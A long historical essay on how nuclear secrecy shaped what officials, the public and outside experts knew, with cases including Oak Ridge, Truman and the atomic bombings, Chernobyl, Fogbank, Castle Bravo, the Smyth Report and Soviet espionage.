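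His argument is hard to reconcile with *Reynolds* and with decades of failed information requests, but those disputes were over papers in the government's own files. The government has done much worse when trying to stop others from publishing. It lost the Pentagon Papers case in 1971 and dropped the *Progressive* case before an appeals court could rule. So an official who felt safe refusing a historian's request could still reasonably worry about suing a magazine.

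## What secrecy does to the people inside it

Secrecy also keeps information from people who hold clearances. Compartmentalization limits what any one spy can give away, but it can also hide a danger from everyone who could prevent it.

Suppose a factory employs 1,000 people, and an accident will happen unless somebody notices that the storeroom holds more of a material than is safe. If 200 people know the safe limit, 50 know how much is in the storeroom, and the two groups overlap only by chance, about ten people will know both. If the rules put the limit and the inventory in separate compartments, nobody will know both, although 250 people will each know one of them.

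The need-to-know rule is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if somebody recognises the need. The storekeeper won't ask for the limit unless he suspects there is one, the physicist who calculated it won't offer it unless she knows about the storeroom, and the security officer between them may not know about either. Compartments can therefore stop staff from combining facts into a warning, which is the same kind of combining that officials who invoke the mosaic theory fear from enemies.

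### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos during the war, described such a case involving the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched uranium for the bomb. He told the story in a 1975 talk that he later included in his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985).

By his account, senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were enriching uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the people under them did not know what they were making. Army officers knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, and they thought the plant was safe because it would never hold that much at once. Physicists at Los Alamos knew that in some conditions a much smaller amount could start a reaction that would kill people nearby, but they did not know how the plant stored its uranium.

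Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, discovered the problem while visiting Oak Ridge on other business. He saw how workers were moving the uranium and asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purer. They saw no reason not to. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, then had Segrè go through the plant and note where uranium would collect, while two groups of physicists worked out how much could safely accumulate in one place.

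Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the results. An officer told him he could not describe the physics to the plant's engineers. On Oppenheimer's advice, Feynman replied that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the engineers understood the physics. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

Feynman told the story thirty years later, and he liked a good story, so he may have embellished the dialogue and his own central role. The organisational part is easier to believe because it follows from the rules. Even by Groves's need-to-know standard, Oak Ridge should have had the information from the start, but nobody who controlled access understood why.

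The Army made an exception when Los Alamos asked for one, and no accident happened, but that depended on Segrè's chance observation. It would have been safer to give a few people the job of looking for hazards across compartments. They would have known more than the rules normally allowed, but that would have been a much smaller security risk than briefing the whole plant.

### What Truman knew about the bombings

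In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (December 2025), Wellerstein argues that Harry Truman understood only after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima that it was a city, and that nobody warned him about the second bomb. Summarising the book in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein calls these conclusions "more likely than not". Historians have tended to assume that Truman knew what the bombs would hit, because presidents can ask for any secret.

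Truman learned about the Manhattan Project in a 45-minute briefing only after Roosevelt died in April 1945, according to *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will* (Horgan, 2026), a review by one of Wellerstein's colleagues. Stalin had learned about it from his spies years earlier.

The one decision Truman helped to make before the bombings was to spare Kyoto. Military planners had put Japan's old capital at the top of their target list, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted it removed and asked Truman to back him. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein thinks Stimson exaggerated the difference between Kyoto and Hiroshima to get his way. Truman then mistook a choice between two cities for a choice between a city and a military base.

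The main evidence is a journal Truman kept at the Potsdam conference. On 25 July, after talking to Stimson, he wrote that "the target will be a purely military one" and that soldiers and sailors would be the target, not women and children. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that it made more sense to think Truman believed this than to assume he was misleading anyone.

Several drafts of Truman's radio address of 9 August also called Hiroshima "purely a military base". Stimson showed him an aerial photograph of the destroyed city on the morning of 8 August, and the word "purely" was gone by the time Truman spoke the next evening. Soldiers made up less than a tenth of the casualties. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Stimson's notes on his briefings contain no record of his telling Truman that civilians would die. Truman also received a sample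 announcement that named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target.

Mitchell (2014), writing before Wellerstein's book, read the same broadcast differently and thought Truman was taking care to present Hiroshima as a military base. Wellerstein's best evidence against this reading is Truman's journal, since Truman had no public to persuade when he wrote it. But Truman did not usually keep a diary, and he may have written this one with later readers in mind.

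Truman also seems to have had a chance to learn more. James Byrnes, soon to be his secretary of state, sat on the committee that recommended dropping the bomb on a war plant surrounded by workers' houses, and Byrnes later wrote that he had reported its conclusions to Truman. Someone who heard that description could still have pictured a military site, but the historian Peter Kuznick writes that the planners aimed at the civilian part of Hiroshima.

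The claim about Nagasaki is harder to establish. Under the strike order of 25 July, the Air Forces were to drop further bombs as soon as the bombs were ready, so Truman should have expected more than one if he read it. Wellerstein told Thomas that he had seen no contemporary evidence that Truman did. Stimson and General George Marshall approved the order and may not have thought Truman needed to see it. But Wellerstein concedes that the records are incomplete.

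On 10 August Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission, and he told his cabinet that he hated the idea of killing "all those kids". He may have reacted this way because he had just had a nasty surprise, or because Japan had just offered to surrender and he had less reason to keep bombing.

A gap in the files can mislead historians about what a president knew. Moynihan inferred from declassified records that Truman had never learned of Venona, the Army programme that decoded Soviet spies' messages. National Review's *D.C. Confidential* (1998) repeated this as fact. But Aftergood pointed out in *Issues in Science and Technology* that Truman had received some of the Venona information.

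Reviewers have mostly accepted Wellerstein's account. Ross, a doctoral student in history, calls the argument about 1945 the book's most original and provocative. Lauder, a retired CIA officer who reviewed the book in *The Burden of the Bomb*, thinks the case is strong. Cirincione, in *Why Was Nagasaki the Last City Bombed?*, agrees that Truman never decided to drop the bombs and just did not stop a process already under way. Michael Gordin, a historian at Princeton, praised the book in an endorsement on its website, but an endorsement is not an independent test of the argument. The claim about Hiroshima seems much better supported than the claim about Nagasaki, because Truman's own words support it directly.

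Secrecy only partly explains what Truman did not know. It had kept him out of the project before he became president. In 1943, when he was a senator investigating military waste, he dropped an inquiry into the project's factories because Stimson asked him to. Secrecy also meant that few people around him knew enough to correct a mistake.

But by July 1945 Truman could have asked whatever he liked. Wellerstein himself, quoted by Ross, writes that Truman was "comfortable delegating essentially every decision" about the bomb. Lauder thinks Truman's behaviour fits an older theory by the political scientist Warner Schilling, that presidents decide as little as they can to keep their options open. Stimson also could not have told Truman everything, because the advisers themselves were unsure what the bomb would do. The Washington Times (2007), reviewing an earlier book by Gordin, reports his argument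 that the advisers could not agree whether it was a unique weapon or a much larger conventional one.

Truman responded by taking more control himself. According to Wellerstein, he largely kept atomic weapons away from the military after the war, and in 1948 he lectured its leaders that the bomb "isn't a military weapon".

### The number nobody wrote down

When the Atomic Energy Commission reported to Truman in April 1947, Lilienthal said the number of bombs aloud instead of writing it down. According to figures released decades later, the stockpile was nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947.

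Keeping the number of bombs out of the files prevented spies from stealing it there. This mattered because American leaders hoped that the bomb would deter the Soviet Union, and Stalin might have been bolder if he had known how few there were. But a number passed on by word of mouth is easy to misremember and hard to check, and anyone who hasn't been told it has to guess.

*Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, an online essay that draws on research by the historian David Rosenberg, reports that top officials outside the Atomic Energy Commission did not know the size of the nuclear stockpile as it grew. The essay includes Truman among them, which cannot be entirely right, since Lilienthal had told him the figure in 1947. Military planners needed the number. An officer who assumed he had a hundred bombs when there were thirteen might spend months on a plan nobody could carry out.

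The essay's more interesting argument is about the 1950s, when weapons were no longer scarce and the arsenal grew to about 18,000 by 1960. Each military service planned separately, without stated war aims from which to work out how many weapons were enough. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, criticised the idea of concentrating attacks on enemy weapons. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, did not share its intelligence with the analysts and could therefore dismiss their objections as uninformed.

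Service rivalry explains some of this. Each service wanted its own weapons and budget, so it had reasons to plan alone even without secrecy. Secrecy made it easier to avoid criticism. The essay recommends dividing information by objective instead of by agency, so that everyone working on a war plan would see what the plan depended on. It also argues that a government that cannot trust its senior planners with such information should find other planners.

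### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Soviet officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency that the operators had broken the rules, and the agency's safety advisers largely accepted this. In 1992, with more Soviet evidence available, the advisers' report INSAG-7 put much more of the blame on the reactor's design.

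In some conditions, the emergency shutdown system at Chernobyl could briefly increase the reactor's power before reducing it. Engineers had observed this effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. Chernobyl's operating instructions also did not make clear that a limit on withdrawing the control rods was important for safety. A 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad was an earlier warning, but staff at other plants learned little from it.

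The way Soviet ministries divided the work made this worse. The plants in Lithuania and near Leningrad belonged to the ministry that built nuclear weapons, which had also overseen the reactor's design. Chernobyl belonged to the electricity ministry. The people who needed the warnings therefore worked for a different ministry from the people who had seen them, and the weapons ministry was much more secretive.

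The designers did not hide everything, though. According to INSAG-7, they wrote to other plants about the shutdown problem and said they would restrict how operators used the control rods, but the restrictions never came. Many specialists apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. So at least part of the warning reached the plants, but no one acted on it or made sure that the operators understood it.

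INSAG-7 also criticised weak regulation, pressure to produce electricity, a poor safety culture and operators who did not take the rules seriously enough. Fixing the reactors would have been expensive, and their designers would have had to admit a mistake.

An American accident helps to separate secrecy from these other causes. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send clearer instructions to its other customers. It had not done so by March 1979, when much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and part of the reactor core melted. The warning did not reach the operators there because the company failed to deal with its own correspondence, not because of state secrecy.

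Secrecy probably made more difference to how quickly people could find and correct the faults. A presidential commission published its findings on Three Mile Island within months, while the fuller account of Chernobyl took six years, and much of the world blamed the operators in the meantime. Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues cite the legal scholar Sudha Setty, who notes that nuclear secrecy in the United States also covered up malfunctions that did serious harm to people and the environment.

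### Fogbank

A government can also lose the knowledge it keeps secret. Fogbank is the code name for a classified material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped. When it began refurbishing the warheads in the 2000s, it found that it no longer knew how to make the material.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of how it made a classified warhead material, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The agency spent $69 million dealing with the problem, which helped delay the first refurbished warhead by a year.

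Some of the missing knowledge had never been written down. Engineers who eventually restarted production of Fogbank found that modern processing removed an impurity that the original material had depended on. The people who made it in the 1980s had tacit knowledge, skill learned through practice and personal contact rather than from documents, but they had not known that the impurity mattered.

The auditors blamed record-keeping, staff turnover and management, not secrecy. Open industries also lose production knowledge when they close a line and the workers retire. Even an open archive could not have contained the fact about the impurity, because nobody had discovered it.

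Secrecy removed most of the usual ways to recover the lost knowledge. An ordinary manufacturer that forgets a process may be able to relearn some of it from a competitor, a supplier, a textbook or a university laboratory. Few people outside the weapons programme could legally have known about Fogbank, so the agency had to rely on its own files and former employees. Secrecy contributed less to the loss than bad management did, but it made the loss harder to repair, which is why an agency that keeps knowledge secret has to preserve it much more carefully.

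### Estimates of the Soviet economy

Moynihan made the most ambitious claim about what secrecy does to officials. He wrote in *Secrecy* (1998) that secrecy "prevented American government from accurately assessing the enemy", and his main example was the CIA's failure to foresee the Soviet collapse. He argued that Presidents Carter and Reagan planned their defence policies around estimates that had never faced public criticism, and that the country went deep into debt to arm itself against a rival that was falling apart.

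National Review disputed this. It cited economists who examined the CIA's record for a House committee in 1991 and found that the agency had "regularly reported the steady decline in the Soviet growth rate" and had pointed to deep structural problems. The magazine also argued that the policy succeeded because the arms race hastened the Soviet collapse. That may be a good defence of the policy, but it doesn't show that the estimates were accurate.

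The economists' finding is more relevant, but it answers only part of Moynihan's complaint, because an agency can be right about growth and wrong about size. Suppose the Soviet economy was really 30 per cent as large as the American one, but the CIA put it at 55 per cent. If the CIA correctly reported that Soviet growth had slowed from 5 per cent a year to 2 per cent, it would deserve credit for spotting the decline while still making the economy look almost twice its true size. (These figures are invented, but many critics did think the CIA had overestimated the level.)

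The main difficulty for Moynihan's argument is that many of the CIA's economic estimates were public. The agency had published studies of the Soviet economy through a congressional committee for decades. In the early 1980s the émigré economist Igor Birman argued in print that the CIA's figures were much too high, and officials could have read him without a clearance. Moynihan himself had said in 1979 that the Soviet Union might break up, relying on open evidence such as its ethnic tensions.

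Moynihan's argument is stronger for military spending, where estimates depended more on classified evidence. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent. Outsiders could see the new estimate but not all the evidence for it, so they could not easily judge whether it was right.

Soviet secrecy probably distorted the American estimates more than American secrecy did. The CIA had to work from Soviet statistics that were incomplete and often misleading, and senior Soviet officials did not necessarily have better ones. Mikhail Gorbachev recalls in his *Memoirs* that in the early 1980s, when he already sat on the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, he and a colleague asked to see the state budget before advising on a price increase. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, told them they were asking too much.

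## What secrecy does to public and outside expert understanding

People without clearances have to base their understanding of a technology on what officials release, what leaks, and what they can work out themselves. In *Removing Knowledge*, Galison (2004) asked how officials decide what to withhold, and how much they withhold.

### Choosing what to remove

Galison argues that nobody can suppress a science without some theory of how it works. The Defense Department's handbook for writing classification guides told officials to find out what scientists had already published on a subject and what foreign governments probably knew. Officials then had to decide which facts gave the United States an advantage by asking, "What are the things that really make this effort work?" A historian of science might ask the same question to explain the work, but officials asked it to stop others from repeating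 it. Galison therefore calls classification an "antiepistemology", the reverse of a theory of how people gain knowledge.

Some secrets are brief and soon go out of date, such as the fact that two tanks have broken down. Scientific secrets are much harder to contain. The theory of how neutrons spread through uranium fills volumes and stays true forever, and any competent physicist with the right equipment can discover it.

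Officials can try to protect such knowledge by classifying a whole field, but classified documents then accumulate and hinder industry and the government's own scientists. They can instead classify selected facts and leave the rest of the field open, but the open material helps outsiders infer what is missing. Galison compares this selective approach to making an image unreadable by removing a few vital pixels.

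Uranium enrichment shows how the selective approach works. Between 1946 and 1952, officials released the basic physics of electromagnetic separation, then more of the theory, then the design and performance of individual machines. By 1952, the main remaining secret was that the machines belonged to the plant at Oak Ridge. Research on a newer method stays open until the method shows "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities, and then becomes Restricted Data. By then, journals have published the early results and graduate students have learned the techniques.

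Galison probably underrates selective secrecy, and one of his own examples is evidence against his view. He notes that German physicists spent the war struggling with heavy water, and they did so partly because Fermi withheld a single carbon measurement.

### How large the classified world is

Galison estimated that the classified world was five to ten times larger than the open literature in libraries. In 2001 American officials made about 33 million classification decisions. At ten pages each, that came to 330 million new secret pages, while Harvard's libraries added about 60 million pages. Twenty-five years at the 2001 rate would produce about 8 billion secret pages, or 4 billion if the rate had risen steadily from zero. Galison put the Library of Congress at 7.5 billion pages. He also compared the number of people with clearances, 4 million, with the number of college professors, 500,000.

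That ratio roughly fits the yearly additions and the number of people, but not the holdings. Adding the half-billion older pages that Galison thought were still secret to his higher figure gives 8.5 billion, only slightly more than the Library of Congress, and adding them to his lower figure gives 4.5 billion, which is less. He also tried to check the total against the cost of security, but the arithmetic doesn't work. If agencies spent $5.5 billion a year at 30 cents a document, they were guarding about 18 billion documents, or 180 billion pages, but he reports only 7.5 billion.

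Galison's figure of ten pages per decision is uncertain too. An official commission used three in 1994, which would cut his total from 8 billion pages to about 2.5 billion. Nearly all the decisions were also derivative, so many of the pages repeated secrets already on file, whereas libraries buy few duplicates. Galison admitted that nobody had a good count. In 1995, for example, the National Research Council put the Energy Department's classified holdings at 280 million pages, ten times an estimate from a few years earlier.

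Other writers repeated the estimate with less of this caution. Roebke calls it a "count" and says the secret documents would overflow every library in the world. Galison's figures support a smaller claim, that the government was probably producing secret pages faster than a great library was acquiring open ones. We can learn little from that about what outsiders failed to understand, because that depends on which pages they could not read.

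### The Smyth Report and the physicists' bomb

The Smyth Report gave the public its first technical account of the bomb and had sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, according to Shapin. Even physicists who had worked on the Manhattan Project learned from it what other parts of the project had done.

Smyth had meant to write a full history first and remove the secrets later. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, quotes an April 1945 letter in which Smyth told Oppenheimer what had to be cut. The reviewers wanted to cut all the work on solving the bomb's ordnance problems. Groves also wanted to cut the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because average scientists could hardly do such work without materials they couldn't get. Nobody objected to the nuclear physics. The published report has only two paragraphs on Hanford, the complex in Washington State that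 made plutonium and used about a fifth of the project's resources.

This led readers to overestimate the physicists' role in building the bomb. In August 1944 the physics divisions at Los Alamos had about 20 per cent of the laboratory's staff, only slightly more than its administration. For years after his report came out, Smyth received angry letters from chemists and metallurgists whose work he had barely mentioned.

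Rebecca Press Schwartz, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the report, found the same emphasis on physics in later histories of the bomb. She blamed both the security rules and Smyth's own view, as a physicist, of which science was interesting. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, thinks her readers have underestimated the second cause, since physicists started the project and held most of its senior scientific posts. Smyth might therefore have favoured physics even without censorship, though he would surely have given Hanford more than two paragraphs.

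The historian Jimena Canales has suggested another motive: officials played down chemistry to keep the public from associating the bomb with poison gas. Wellerstein found no sign of this in the many surviving drafts and letters. Officials began to fear the comparison only after Japan reported radiation sickness, and Smyth had finished by then.

In *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, Graham (2025) calls the Smyth report an intelligence operation meant to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, replied that the report was accurate and simply showed people where the limits of secrecy lay. Smyth's letter supports von Hippel on intent, because Smyth had written about the missing subjects and the reviewers cut those passages. But Graham is right that readers could misunderstand how hard the engineering had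 been even if they learned nothing false from the book.

Some outside scientists tried to fill the gaps. At the University of Pennsylvania, physicists who had worked on radar and sonar held seminars on the science behind the report and submitted a book for publication in 1946. Security concerns delayed it until 1948, and the physicists agreed to leave out implosion, according to a letter one author's son wrote in response to Graham's article.

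### The belief in one atomic secret

A report full of physics encouraged the mistaken idea that the bomb depended on a single hidden discovery. Truman told his secretary of state in September 1945 that there was no "precious secret" to steal, and Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in November that the secrets worth keeping were practical methods of production. But many American politicians, Shapin writes, believed that other countries could build a bomb only if American secrets got out, and that vigilance could prevent this.

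People who believed the bomb depended on a single secret expected the American monopoly to last as long as the government caught the spies. Many scientists thought it would last only until the Soviet Union had enough uranium, factories and trained people, perhaps five years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Some people expected a longer wait without believing in a single secret. Groves, for example, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years, largely because he was buying up the world's good uranium ore.

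People who believed there was a single secret to the bomb thought an early Soviet bomb looked like the result of theft. The arrest of Klaus Fuchs in 1950 seemed to prove them right, since he had passed on a great deal of design information. When Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced the Rosenbergs to death the following year, he said they had given the Soviet Union the bomb years early and so helped cause the Korean War. One of the main exhibits at their trial was a sketch of the implosion bomb by Ethel Rosenberg's brother, a machinist at Los Alamos. The Rosenbergs' own lawyer asked the court to seal the sketch, as if it held the secret of the bomb. Physicists who saw it years later thought it was crude.

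Wellerstein doubts that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by much, if at all, according to Lebovic and Mistry (in Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues). He may be too dismissive of spying, because the first Soviet bomb copied the Nagasaki design. But Soviet engineers still had to make plutonium and measure the properties of their own materials, down to the solder.

Loyalty investigators gave theoretical physicists particular trouble. Kaiser (2007), in *“Atomic Secrets,” Physicists, and the Cold War*, counts more than a dozen cases against theorists between 1948 and 1954. All had some connection to Oppenheimer, which may explain why investigators chose them. Kaiser thinks the changing image of the theorist also helps explain the charge, because if the bomb's secret was an idea, a theorist could carry it in his head. But investigators also had a more direct reason for suspicion, since Fuchs, who had spied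 for the Soviet Union, was a theorist.

The belief persists. When Donald Trump kept classified documents at his Florida home after his first presidency, commentators paid special attention to reports that some were about nuclear weapons. Wellerstein explained, with some regret, that documents about intelligence sources probably mattered more.

### Castle Bravo

Misunderstanding the bomb's history did most readers no physical harm. Misunderstanding fallout, the radioactive dust from a nuclear explosion, could kill them.

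On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had underestimated how much one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute. The explosion turned coral into radioactive dust, which the wind blew east over inhabited atolls. Forecasters had warned the night before that the winds were becoming less favourable, but the commanders went ahead.

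Officials knew from earlier tests that fallout could be dangerous, but they had little data on bombs of this size. Within hours of the explosion, radiation exceeded the range of instruments on Rongerik, an atoll with an American weather station. The military evacuated the Americans from Rongerik the next day and the people of nearby Rongelap on 3 March. By then, many of the islanders had been vomiting.

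On 11 March the Atomic Energy Commission announced it had moved 28 Americans and 236 islanders during a "routine atomic test". It said they had received some radiation but had no burns and were well. Many of the Rongelap people developed burns soon afterwards.

Three days after the announcement, the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat, reached port with 23 men suffering from radiation sickness, one of whom died that September. The boat had been outside the danger zone the United States had published. On 31 March Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, told reporters that it must have been well inside the zone and blamed the men's skin injuries on chemicals in the coral. He was willing to talk about the blast at the same press conference, where he said that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city.

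Japanese scientists analysed the ash from the boat and found uranium-237, which forms when very fast neutrons strike ordinary uranium. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had left the Manhattan Project, heard about the results from one of them. He worked out that the bomb must have contained a lot of ordinary uranium, and that splitting it had supplied much of the energy and most of the fallout. People had tended to assume that a hydrogen bomb would be relatively clean, because fusion itself leaves little long-lived radioactivity. In the United States, the physicist Ralph Lapp used published information to estimate how large an area such a bomb could contaminate.

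On 15 February 1955, nearly a year after the test, the commission published its own account, reporting that fallout had contaminated about 7,000 square miles, an area slightly smaller than Wales, so badly that people there might have died without shelter or prompt evacuation. In the meantime, American civil defence planners had relied on evacuating cities by road, which could have left people in the open under the fallout.

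The commission had some reason to keep quiet about what was in the ash because, as Roebke notes, fallout from a hydrogen bomb could reveal the bomb's design. But foreign governments could collect the dust themselves, and the commission could have published a map of the dangerous areas without saying what the bomb contained. Some of the delay came from measuring the fallout, which took months. The early statements about burns and the fishing boat are harder to excuse.

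### The hydrogen bomb debate

Very few people took part in the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, secretly recommended against a crash programme, partly because they thought such a weapon could be used only to kill civilians in enormous numbers. Days later a senator calling for more secrecy blurted out on live television that American scientists were working on a weapon a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Truman responded by tightening secrecy, and in January 1950 he announced that work would continue.

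The leak did not make the public more cautious. Falcone, in Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, cites Wellerstein's judgment that once people knew about the weapon, Truman had little choice but to approve it. Falcone concludes that openness and pacifism are quite separate.

He is right about what happened, but the episode is a poor test of openness. The public learned how powerful the bomb might be but not why the government's best-informed scientists opposed it, because their report stayed classified until the 1970s. Partial disclosure like this favours whichever side can make its case in public, and the bomb's supporters could point to the Soviet test.

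Secrecy also limited what Congress could judge. In 1951 members of its atomic energy committee were supposed to oversee the weapons programme but did not know its size. They prepared to ask how many nuclear weapons the country had and where it kept them. The law entitled them to know, according to Roebke, but the secretary of defense, George Marshall, had refused an earlier request.

### Inspecting weapons that nobody may look at

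Arms inspectors are also outsiders, and they need some information about a weapon to confirm that it exists. Wellerstein (2016), in *Secrecy, verification, and purposeful ignorance*, gives the example of Russia showing American inspectors a row of containers and saying that each holds a warhead awaiting destruction. If some of the warheads are fake, Russia has more left than it admits. But neither country will let the other look inside, and even detailed radiation readings might reveal a warhead's design.

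Researchers at Princeton have found a way round this using a zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30, 70 and 40 neutrons would pass through a real warhead to three detectors. Before the inspection, the owner secretly loads the detectors with 70, 30 and 60 counts. A real warhead then brings every detector to exactly 100, so the inspector learns that the object is genuine but learns nothing about its design. A steel dummy would almost certainly give different totals.

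The owner might cheat by loading the detectors to suit the dummy. To prevent this, he must prepare two sets, and the inspector randomly picks which to use on the suspect object and which on a warhead that both sides accept as real. If the owner has loaded either set for a dummy, he has at least an even chance of getting caught each time. The researchers demonstrated the principle in 2016 with seven detectors, but no treaty uses it yet.

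Wellerstein calls the method a "contortion" that would be unnecessary if warhead designs were not secret. He also reports better reasons than habit for keeping them secret. An enemy who knew exactly what a warhead contained might learn how many neutrons would disable it, and most countries would not want smaller nuclear powers to study their designs. He adds that a test that requires no trust would be useful even if designs were not secret.

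Secrecy has damaged arms control. The Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because Stalin's government could not accept foreign inspectors moving freely around the Soviet Union. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret programme after signing. Some of the programme's scientists later said intelligence officers had told them the Americans were probably cheating too.

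### What people do with open information

An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. When this power attracted attention around the time of Trump's first election, Wellerstein found that even experts were too ready to say they did not know enough to assess the danger or recommend changes. He thinks they were wrong, and Roebke recalls that Wellerstein published a clear history of the subject ten days after the 2016 election. Wellerstein was struck more that these experts accepted the secrecy, and that he did not see them asking the government to release whatever information they thought they lacked.

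In an interview for The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein says that people feel they are "straying into a dangerous zone" when they discuss nuclear weapons, and that the result is a "group think bubble". This is one historian's impression, which he doesn't support with a survey. But people don't need to know how a warhead is designed to argue about whether one person should be able to start a nuclear war, and outsiders have understood harder subjects, as Morland did with the hydrogen bomb.

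Releasing information does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Falcone writes that reporters often ignored the technical detail behind nuclear decisions. They showed little interest in the cooperative aims of Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme to share civilian nuclear technology, and wanted to know whether it would give away the "secret". Rindzevičiūtė answers that the public was indifferent partly because industry lobbied to keep it that way and institutions refused to collect data on radiation hazards.

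After Castle Bravo, some people collected the data themselves. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis gathered hundreds of thousands of baby teeth and found that levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests, had risen in children born as testing increased. Fear of fallout became one of the main reasons the public pressed for an end to the tests, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere.

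## What secrecy has achieved and what it has cost research

Governments accept the harm that secrecy does at home because they expect it to keep dangerous technology from their enemies, and sometimes it has. Withholding Fermi's carbon measurement helped set back German reactor research. Germany also kept using ciphers the Allies had broken, because the Allies hid their success.

In both cases historians can tell from German records what the enemy failed to learn. Usually no such records exist, because governments seldom explain why they gave up on a weapon or never tried to build one. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. Secrecy may have helped limit the number, but so may the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, American promises to defend allies, and controls on uranium and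 plutonium. These all operated at the same time, so the number of nuclear states doesn't show what secrecy contributed.

Wellerstein doubts that secrecy contributed much. The National Interest quotes him as saying that it may only "slow things down a little bit", and he would rather limit what countries can build than what people can know. He is probably right that limiting what countries can build works better. But a few years can be long enough to negotiate a treaty or outlast a hostile government, so even a short delay may be valuable.

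### Espionage and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union is the best case for measuring that delay, because its spies got round American secrecy and historians know much of what they took. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws partly on notes from Soviet intelligence files, puts the total at about 10,000 pages of technical material. The material included the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which Moscow received from two spies. The second copy reassured Soviet officials that the first was not an FBI trick, which mattered because the project's leaders had reason to fear execution if their first test failed.

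The Soviet Union learned some of what it knew about the American atomic bomb from the Smyth Report, which the US government had published, rather than from spies. Stalin decided to follow the American route as closely as possible because he thought it the fastest and most reliable, and the report described that route in outline. The historian Michael Gordin, whom the essay quotes, writes that Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems and as a primer for thousands of new engineers.

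The essay concludes that spying most likely sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years anyway. The historian David Holloway suggested that without spying the first test would probably have come in 1951 or 1952, two or three years after the actual test on 29 August 1949. His estimate is plausible because Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in 1951. Wellerstein thinks spying saved less time, if any.

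The disagreement depends partly on which task was slower. A country has to produce the nuclear material and work out a design, and it can do both at once. If the material takes four years and the design three, the bomb takes four, and a stolen design that saves a year of design work does not make the bomb ready any sooner. Producing the material seems to have been the slower task in the Soviet Union.

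But spies helped with that too. They sent reports on separating uranium, plans of the Oak Ridge plant and data from a Canadian reactor. Western countries had bought the best uranium ore, leaving the Soviet Union with poorer ore that would have made enriched uranium slow and expensive to produce but was good enough for plutonium. By revealing how to use plutonium in a bomb, the spies made the ore purchases less effective, as well as weakening secrecy.

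If Holloway is right, completely effective secrecy would have gained the United States two or three more years against the Soviet Union, its most capable rival. The Manhattan Project's secrecy fell far short of that, partly because several agencies shared the job of catching spies. It is also uncertain whether the extra years would have mattered. In early 1950, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test, Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South, but he had only a handful of bombs and might have approved it without them.

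### What documents do not carry

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might be next to build a bomb. According to declassified records quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the aim was to learn whether a few capable physicists using only open information "could produce a credible weapon design". Livermore picked three physicists with recent doctorates because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the experiment in writing, and the laboratory sent back a result. In 1967 Livermore concluded that their design was credible.

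That is strong evidence that keeping the design secret was no longer much of a barrier to trained physicists, but weaker evidence about how close a small country was to having a bomb. The three never had to produce nuclear material or build anything, and Livermore gave them test results that a real country would have needed its own experts and equipment to get. By 1964 they could also draw on almost twenty years of official releases, so the exercise is little evidence of what secrecy achieved in the 1940s.

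*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that building a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge. The physicists who started the Manhattan Project had expected the design to be the easy part. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

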